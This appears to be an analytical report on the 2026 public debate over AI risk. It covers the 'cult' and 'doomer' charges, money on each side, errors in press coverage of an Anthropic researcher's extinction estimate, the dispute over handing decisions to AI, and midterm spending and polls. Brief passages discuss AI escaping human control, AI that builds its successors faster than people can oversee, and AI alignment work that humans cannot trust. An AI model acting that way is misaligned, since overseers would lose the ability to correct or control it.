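Andreessen had also called the AI risk movement a cult in 2023. In September and October 2026, several writers revived that charge, some of whom were not allies of the AI industry. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, describes everyone in the field outside Yudkowsky's circle as "in effect, a smokescreen". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, gives a long history of the same community, including what he calls "abusive experiments" and "race science". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and regards Anthropic as basically part of it.

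Serious misconduct in a small, close community would be a good reason to hesitate before giving its members public power. Duncan makes roughly that argument. He thinks the history matters because people from the community now want the public to trust them about AI. But such misconduct has no bearing on whether a very capable AI system would escape human control. Gyges's "smokescreen" is wrong as a description of the field, since Hinton and Bengio, for instance, spent their careers in mainstream computer science.

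In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, argued that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. He also argued that the network helped Coxon publicise his resignation. Goertzel did not see Coxon as an ordinary programmer who had become frightened by his own work, but he added that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

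If Goertzel is right, some news coverage misrepresented how Coxon came to be worried. But campaigners normally plan publicity, and a fear that Coxon held before he worked for either company can't have started as their marketing. Goertzel's charge therefore makes the corporate plot less likely.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, is just as rude about safety researchers, comparing them to people paid to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at us. Greenwood complains that such people crowd out experienced safety engineers. Greenwood's preferred model is the slow, boring, bureaucratic process that produced America's drone rules, which is close to what Sacks fears most.

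The Dossier accused "plenty of" AI doomers of advocating "terrorist-like behavior" without naming any. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the motive for a violent attack in April 2026 to ideas common among people who fear extinction from AI. It also reports that people in AI safety rebuked the attack, while some AI opponents outside the movement celebrated it. The campaign group PauseAI condemned it along with "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The attack is evidence that a frightening message can reach a dangerous person, which campaigners need to take seriously, but it doesn't show that they want violence.

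### "Left-wing"

The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* claimed that Anthropic's safety work was a way to impose progressive opinions. As evidence, it cited how chatbots answer questions about gender and climate. A company whose chatbot gets all of those answers wrong could still be right about the danger of losing control of a more capable system.

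Sanders and Steve Bannon both want limits on AI, but the label "left-wing" fits only Sanders. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes conservatives whose objections to AI range from unemployment and child protection to theology. Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican, was one of the senators who pressed the issue at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents that autumn, according to an attendee whose account Mowshowitz reproduces.

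### Money on both sides

The claim that AI safety has rich backers is true. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as firm supporters of effective altruism. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for AI Impacts' surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. According to the Dossier, he also invested early in Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes much of Tallinn's giving. In October it offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI labs inspect each other, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

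The Dossier's estimate that large donors have given "untold millions (maybe billions at this point)" is too vague to check. Torres expects Anthropic's share sale to bring billions more to effective altruism. That would create a conflict of interest, because groups that advise governments on AI could depend on one AI company's success. It would also give them a financial reason to oppose the complete halt that critics say they want.

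Their opponents have plenty of money too. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz founded the political fund Leading the Future with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman had been due to give it a second $25 million but withdrew that autumn, according to links in Shapira, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. One $25 million donation is larger than the upper end of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize. This makes it hard to believe that the dispute is between a rich lobby and ordinary citizens, although it doesn't compare the two sides' total funding, and research grants serve a different purpose from election advertising.

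Arguments about financial motives can easily be used against the people who make them. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warning because he runs an AI company should, by the same reasoning, ignore Huang's reassurance, because Huang's company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump's financial disclosures show he has bought millions of dollars of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies. Peter Thiel, an investor who helped fund the start of Vance's political career, has also funded parts of effective altruism.

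### The Model Republic analysis

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and campaigns for them to be more accountable, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, describes how he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) and identify dozens of accounts that promoted hostile descriptions of AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

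All of these themes had circulated before, and Johnston found that each rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House. He names the industry-affiliated groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, as well as Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. He also names Andreessen Horowitz and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

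Johnston calls this a concerted messaging campaign, but his data can't prove that. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so the number of posts about AI safety, including friendly ones, would have risen that week. People who agree often post similar things on the same day without being told to. Better evidence of coordination would be a shared script, payments, or messages arranging who would post what.

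His method has other weaknesses. His keywords pick out accounts that attack effective altruism, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. AI tools can misread sarcasm or mistake a quotation for an endorsement. One of the nine categories, the argument about liability law, is an ordinary policy position that people can hold without attacking anybody. Johnston also has a stake in the answer, and he had made a similar accusation in January, when *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill on chip exports to China.

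These objections don't undermine Johnston's more modest finding that people and groups with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation did a lot to spread the backlash, while accusing the other side of running a paid influence campaign. He concedes that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve scrutiny. He also found heavy posting by critics with no known industry ties, among them Brian Roemmele and the health blogger Mike Adams. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about AI safety as hype from the AI industry, which Johnston suspects of organising the attacks.

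## How news organisations sorted and reported the positions

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, news organisations had to explain a debate among many people, few of whom their readers knew. AFP, The New York Times and NPR each published a guide that sorted the participants into groups. AFP sorted them by how they felt about AI, The New York Times by how fast they wanted it to develop, and NPR mostly by the movement they belonged to, so each guide could group the same person with very different people.

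### Three guides to the same people

AFP's guide, which Africanews ran, has three groups. "The doomers" are Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The accelerationists include Andreessen, Sacks, Huang and Yann LeCun. The third group is the big technology companies, which AFP describes as "proceeding with caution". The New York Times covered only executives and politicians, and divided the executives into those who wanted to slow down, those who had shifted, those in the middle and those who wanted to speed up. NPR's guide, which Texas Public Radio published, lists more factions, including "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethicists and the populist right.

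| | AFP | The New York Times | NPR | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doomer | Slow down | Effective altruist | Slower progress under a federal law, but no pause |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doomer | Not included | Safetyist | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomer | Not included | Effective altruist | A halt to frontier development |
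| David Sacks | Accelerationist | Speed up | Tech right | Light federal rules; companies may slow down voluntarily |
| Jensen Huang | Accelerationist | Speed up | Tech right | No halt, but independent evaluation |

AFP's first group obscures the most disagreement. Amodei's company builds the kind of system that Yudkowsky wants nobody to build, and Tegmark organised the 2023 pause letter, which Amodei did not support. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, a policy that assumes companies will go on deploying everything else. A reader of AFP's guide learns that all five men are afraid, but not which of them want training to stop. AFP also put "cult" in quotation marks to attribute it to accelerationists, but used "doomers" in its own voice.

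The New York Times came closer to sorting people by policy, because it grouped them by how fast they thought AI should develop. It put Amodei under "slow down", Altman and Musk under "shifted", and Hassabis and Nadella under "in the middle". Yet all four of the others had just endorsed Amodei's essay or its main idea. "Shifted" is also vague for Musk. According to his entry, he has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 per cent and argued for regulation, but he founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect Trump. His conduct conflicts with his warnings, but the entry contains little evidence that his forecast changed.

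The newspaper's two groups of politicians are just as broad. The "regulate" group includes both Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Senate majority leader John Thune, who wants a "light touch". Thune's position is probably closer to House Speaker Mike Johnson's than to Sanders's. The newspaper put Johnson under "don't regulate", although he acknowledged growing risks and mainly objected to haste.

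NPR sorted and reported the positions best. It told readers that the debate is not a simple clash between two sides, explained how Sanders and Steve Bannon differ over China, and reported that other factions use "doomers" as a derisive name. It also gave AI ethics its own entry, whereas AFP's scheme has no place for someone who wants regulation because hiring software discriminates.

The weak point in NPR's grouping is its distinction between effective altruists, who it says generally provide funding, and safetyists, who do research and campaign. Yudkowsky does research and campaigns, yet NPR listed him as an effective altruist. It also listed Amodei as one because he "is considered to be aligned" with the movement, but didn't say who considers him so. The same entry mentions the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a supporter of the movement, which doesn't help readers understand what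 Amodei or Yudkowsky wants a law to do.

### What happened to Hubinger's 10 per cent

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger wrote of himself and his colleagues, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave a probability only for himself: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* correctly presented the estimate as one man's belief and quoted both sentences. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that the figure was not an official Anthropic estimate. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also accurately reported the number, who gave it and the period it covered, although its subheading compared the odds with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs.

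Other outlets changed at least one part of the claim. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than". The L.A. Times summary changed both the person and the period. The minor site Auton AI News went furthest. Its headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), attributed a probability to Coxon, who had given none.

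| | Whose estimate | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger's own | More than 10% | Next decade |
| CBS News | One researcher's | More than 10% | Next decade |
| Maxwell, headline | One researcher's | 10% | Within 10 years |
| L.A. Times, summary | "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" | More than 10% | This decade |
| Chen, headline | Coxon's | 10% | By 2030 |

The change of date matters because "the next decade" runs to September 2036, while "this decade" has little more than three years left. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 3 per cent would fall before the end of 2029. Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, so he may well put less than an even share in the early years. A headline that puts his or Coxon's estimate at 10 per cent by 2030 could therefore overstate the near-term risk by a factor of three or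 more.

A summary can also alter an estimate by adding a condition. Maxwell's article carried a description of a 10 per cent chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. His figure presumably already allows for the chance that someone develops good safeguards, so his estimate without them would be higher. Chen's article made a smaller change, quoting Hubinger as saying that Anthropic had "no plan" to align superintelligence, when he had written that it did "not yet have a plan".

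Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", but only Coxon had made that claim. Hubinger had written about the next ten years, and Samuel Marks about "the next few years" and extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios printed all three posts directly underneath, so an attentive reader could correct the opening. Axios also admitted that warnings this vague are impossible to check.

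These errors were mostly in headlines and summaries. The L.A. Times and Chen both attributed the estimate correctly further down, but people who read only the top would not see that.

The L.A. Times was less accurate about policy in the body of its article. It wrote that the AI company employees who signed July's open letter had urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, but they had asked for work on the tools a slowdown would need. CBS News quoted their actual request. The L.A. Times also described Sanders's bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence "until a federal regulator establishes safety rules", which is contradictory. The New York Times separated the two measures Sanders wanted: a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced development until a regulator exists.

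### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026 Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed sources, she wrote that it was a "common view" at Anthropic that humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Critics, she wrote, thought this would start a slide towards giving up free will. The headline on the page, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", made the loss of free will sound like the proposal itself rather than what its critics predicted.

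Mills had several kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A common view inside Anthropic favours ceding some decisions to AI | Unnamed sources, with no numbers |
| Some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority | Unnamed people "familiar with internal discussions" |
| Amodei wants to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI | New York Times interview, February 2026 |
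| He thinks democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons | CBS interview, February 2026 |
| He expects AI systems to lead research and give humans orders | Interview, November 2024 |
| He has suggested that AI might distribute economic resources | His 2024 essay, as one possible future |
| A slide described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box" | Document several years old, from a court case |
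| Rival executives reject a handover | Public statements that do not name Anthropic |

Amodei's remarks are on record, but they can't show what his employees think. The claim about employees relies on unnamed sources. Journalists have good reason to protect staff who could lose their jobs for talking, but the reader can't tell how many people spoke, how senior they were, whether they still worked there, or whether "a consensus among some employees" meant a dozen people or a thousand.

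The rival executives' quotes were genuine, but they were less clearly aimed at Anthropic than the headline implied. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Mills acknowledged that neither had named Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, read "top AI executives" as largely code for a line that OpenAI often puts out, and quoted another commentator who took some of Altman's remarks as veiled jabs at Amodei. These are plausible interpretations, not established facts.

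Mills also quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus" and told her it was extremely common in AI safety circles. Ball had explained the phrase in a Harvard lecture in October. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He denied that people agreed it was good.

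In the published version of the lecture, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes how humanity might hand over authority to AI. A company's AI systems might come to do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can, even with AI's help. Managers who insisted on taking part would only slow the company down, so competition would push them to step aside. If this happened across the economy, humans would lose control of it without anyone having decided that they should. Someone can expect this and dread it, so Ball's evidence is much stronger support for the claim that people in the industry think humanity *will* hand over authority than for the claim that they think it *should*.

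Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that, earlier that month, an unnamed man who builds AI at a large, unidentified company told her he saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligent AI. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying. This is only one person's view, and it would be easy to misreport as support for a handover. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, has publicly disavowed a handover.

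Amodei replied in a post within hours. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will", and that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, whose defenders recommend it as faster and more decisive than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to an AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed the whole post.

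He then distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software. He called his view of automating tasks "mixed". It would save many lives, but he listed areas that call for restraint:

- AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control.
- Some deployments may need to slow or stop while workers adjust.
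- Researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on alignment.
- People may prefer to do some things themselves, even badly.

The distinction fits the "life-critical" remark, since a self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions without governing anyone. Mills reported that people who hold the view she described use self-driving cars as their example. The distinction fits the passage on distributing resources less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do and is hard to class as a task like designing a drug. Amodei had offered that idea only as a possibility, and added that the AI's choices could be "derived from human values".

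AFP's account, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, said that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. He did address the one about autonomous weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for them, despite legal sanctions. He did not discuss the "life-critical" remark or the one about AI ordering humans around. AFP made a better point by comparing his post with Anthropic's share-sale filing. Amodei wanted limits on AI that builds AI, while Anthropic said in the filing that each Claude model speeds up development of the next and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September. The two are compatible if people still supervise the work, but AFP noted that Amodei didn't say where the line should be.

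Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticises a position that Amodei does hold. He wants elected governments to have a say in how people use advanced AI. Obsolete objects that nobody voted on whether to build it, and that a democratic process would start with that question.

An Axios spokesperson told Castro, for *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), that the report "speaks for itself" and covered Anthropic's response at length. The original report gave that response one sentence. Axios covered Amodei's denial the same day, including the distinction he drew, in Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. His denial doesn't directly contradict the report, because he can be telling the truth about his own view while some of his employees hold a different one. Neither he nor the spokesperson gave evidence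 about how many do.

The claim became stronger when others rewrote it. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* changed the "common" view to one "prevailing within" the company. The Turkish outlet also described the employees as "associated with" Amodei, which Mills had not done, and left out "in many cases", so they seemed to favour handing over authority in general.

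### Why the coverage keeps finding two sides

Disagreement makes news more easily than agreement, though in November "AI leaders hold similar views on an unsolved problem" would have been closer to the truth than "AI leaders clash". Castro noticed that Altman, too, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and suggested that the executives might disagree less than their rhetoric implied. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had sided with Amodei against his rivals' slogans, so it was also wrong to present the dispute as Anthropic against everyone else.

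The participants also have reasons to exaggerate their differences. Amodei accused some chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they talked about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He had his own interest, since Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares fell below their initial price that day. Reporters who rely on such people for quotations will tend to repeat the contrasts they want to draw.

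Limited space is probably another cause. A guide that introduces 20 unfamiliar people has room for one label each, and a label based on attitude needs less explanation than a position on training limits. Reporters may also routinely include a familiar counter-charge. When Amodei published his policy essay in June, Axios predicted accusations of self-interest in its second paragraph of context, before readers had learned much about the policy. The warning was fair and proved right, but it encouraged readers to consider Amodei's motives first.

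Opposing views can come from within the same camp. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (October 2025), Albergotti examined Sacks's claim that Anthropic's warnings were a commercial tactic. In a section marked as his own view, he judged that the company's leaders "aren't faking it". Under "Room for Disagreement", he then quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who agreed that the staff were sincere but thought the company made it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Shapira criticised Anthropic because he was more worried than its leaders, a position that does not fit a division into doomers and accelerationists.

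These examples do not show how common such distortions are. To measure that, researchers would need to do a content analysis in which they take a systematic sample of stories and record whether each one mentions extinction, whom it quotes and whether its headline matches the source.

### Titles and slogans

Advocates supply some of the simplifications themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which fairly summarises their argument about superintelligence. The title is conditional because they think people can still choose not to build it. But "everyone dies" is the more memorable half, and without the condition, a warning meant to change what people do reads as a prediction they can do nothing about. That reading is close to the resignation that critics associate with "doomers".

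*AI 2027* has a similar problem. By November 2025, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were all later than 2027, but the year in the title is easy to mistake for their forecast. Readers who make that mistake will think the authors were wrong if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, even if events match the dates they gave.

Hubinger's exclamation mark probably also drew attention away from his caveats. His post put "kill all humans!" before "I personally", and several headlines used the first phrase. Coxon's "gambling with our lives" also appeared in the Tom's Hardware headline. Campaigners use short, frightening phrases because they get a warning noticed, but the probability, the date and the proposed remedy then appear in paragraphs that fewer people read.

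Their opponents do the same. Sacks has dismissed calls for more safety measures as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that The New York Times repeated in its guide. The phrase suggests an organised, well-paid lobby, and a reporter who wants to correct that impression needs a paragraph to explain that the people it covers disagree about whether AI companies should exist.

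## Election money, public opinion and federal law, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 Congress and voters had to take sides in the dispute over AI risk. Opponents of state AI laws tried to get the federal government to override them, and two rival political networks with money from the technology industry spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections. If talk of "doomers" had turned the public or lawmakers against regulation, the votes, polls and bills should show signs of it.

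### Two attempts to override the states

Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. In the Senate, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz tied this moratorium to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz and other supporters also voted for removal once they knew they would lose, so the margin was larger than the actual opposition.

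Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and help China catch up. Opponents replied that it would remove state protections when Congress had no rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, led the effort to strike the moratorium. Blackburn talked mostly about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Few of these opponents had ever warned of extinction, so the label "doomer" did not fit most of them.

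Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Trump was still pushing to stop state AI rules that November, while some of his prominent allies saw unrestrained AI as a threat to what he had promised. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement.

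On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, had the Commerce Department list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. He also asked for a federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. In the order, he repeated the arguments about conflicting rules and foreign competition, and added that some state laws might force AI models to give untrue answers. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

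### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with backing from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and warn other politicians. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the Leading the Future network has one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a non-profit that can run advertisements without disclosing its donors.

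Officially, the network supported some regulation. Leading the Future (2025) asked for a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". In practice, its main demand was that federal rules replace state ones. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes this as the policy that the industry and the Trump administration favoured. Even so, the network annoyed the White House by hiring Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking who called the hire "a slap in the face".

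Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its largest known donor is Anthropic.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Zac Moffatt (Republican) and Josh Vlasto (Democrat) | Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican) |
| Main donors | Andreessen and Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, with about half of the money by September 2026 |
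| Money raised | $125 million by early 2026, by its own count | $80 million by September 2026 |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Aim | One light national framework | Stricter oversight |

The figures for Public First's fundraising come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Larger totals of up to $140 million also circulated for Leading the Future, but these combined money received with pledges. Its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly in 2025. Popular Information's figure of $50 million for Brockman included the second $25 million, which he withheld after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's attack on Alex Bores, a New York candidate.

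Smaller groups also took part. Meta started its own super PAC to oppose state rules, and Guardrails Alliance, founded in June 2026, campaigned against candidates the industry supported. The two big networks, whose fight was the most expensive over AI in American politics, both wanted companies to keep building frontier AI. NDTV Profit describes both as unabashed promoters of the technology.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

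Bores, a computer scientist, served in New York's state legislature and was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target.

| What the advertisements said | The record |
|---|---|
| Bores would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI | The RAISE Act does create an office to oversee the largest developers; "dysfunctional" is an opinion |
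| His law would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs" | A forecast that nobody could check before the law took effect |
| Groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" backed him | Inaccurate; individuals connected with effective altruism gave him money, and Bankman-Fried had supported groups in that movement before his arrest |
| He earned hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" | He worked for Palantir, a data company with ICE as a customer; his campaign called the claim false and defamatory |

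Popular Information checked the claim about Bankman-Fried. City & State (2026) covered the dispute over ICE, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, and reports that Bores supports abolishing it. Bores's lawyers demanded that Think Big withdraw the second advertisement, but the committee, which had already spent $326,000 on it, refused.

Wright reports in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* that the narrator in one version of the ad said "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". The committee would have needed evidence that ICE used something Bores had built, and his employment at Palantir doesn't provide it. The attack was also odd coming from this network, because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

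The people behind the network had the strongest commercial reason to make voters dislike AI safety, but their advertisements mostly discussed other subjects. None of the lines reporters quoted from the advertisements about Bores called him a doomer. The reference to Bankman-Fried came closest, since critics often use him to discredit effective altruism. The network then turned to immigration, a subject Manhattan Democrats feel strongly about. Its first advertisement in Texas, for the Republican Chris Gober, didn't mention AI either. It called him a "Trump conservative" and praised American technology investment as a way to beat China.

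Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, including over $13 million from the Public First network. NDTV Profit puts Public First's share at $15 million.

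Lasher had other advantages, so those totals alone don't show that money for AI safety can't win votes. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, supported him with at least $10 million, which brings the outside money on Lasher's side to about $18 million. Lasher was also a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had the governor's endorsement. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, Bores had a 10 per cent chance on the prediction market Kalshi and Lasher had 61 per cent. The day before the vote, Bores had 31 per cent and Lasher had 68.

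Bores's chances therefore tripled while the network was attacking him. Weigel had already called the attack a boost for a candidate who wasn't close to being the frontrunner. It brought him publicity and the donors who paid for much of his campaign's support. But other candidates also faded, and he might have gained their supporters anyway. Measuring the effect of the advertisements would require knowing how he would have fared with no AI money on either side.

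Lasher, who won, supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies involved, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

### The November midterms

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress in November, with a couple of races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates who were going to win anyway. A committee that backs 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance each and eight with a 40 per cent chance each should expect about 41 winners even if its money changes no votes.

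Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. It and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham lost to a Democrat in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists two more Republicans who lost after the network spent over $500,000 on each.

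Candidates the network helps elect don't always side with its donors. It spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation that the donors opposed.

Public First helped Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws, win seats in the House. Wiener also wrote SB 1047. The "doomer" attacks on that bill evidently didn't end his career, although San Francisco was a favorable place for him to run.

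AI had become an election issue by then, mainly because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Voters in 43 cities restricted their construction. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats used unease about data centres to beat Republicans in Texas and Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the message "beat China" did not resonate in places where it needed to.

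These victories are limited evidence of what voters think about AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, Trump was unpopular, and Democrats won in many places for reasons unrelated to AI. People who vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may never have thought about superintelligence.

The evidence on how much AI mattered to voters also looks contradictory. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Just before the election, HR NEWS wrote that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Both can be right, because a person asked only about AI may well call it a major factor but rank it sixth on a list that includes prices and healthcare.

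Some Democrats talked about extinction, but as part of an attack on the rich. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own products might wipe out humanity. Like people who use the word "doomer", he invited listeners to distrust those who give the warning. He concluded that the government should restrain technology leaders.

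### Slow down, but don't stop

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September 2026, in the week after Amodei's first essay on pacing, that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Neither of the loudest groups of campaigners wanted this. The White House and much of the industry wanted to race ahead of China, while MIRI, Pause AI and Bernie Sanders wanted frontier development to halt. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which may be why they didn't want to stop development.

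Other polls that month had similar results. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans holding that view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, respondents who had to choose between the two preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of the world by three to one (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

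Poll results depend a good deal on the exact question. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such a pause, found just under two-thirds of adults "supportive of an immediate pause on development until safety is proven". Respondents could support that pause because it is temporary and has a clear purpose, yet still choose "slow down" when a pollster also offers "stop", which sounds permanent. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when they see no alternative.

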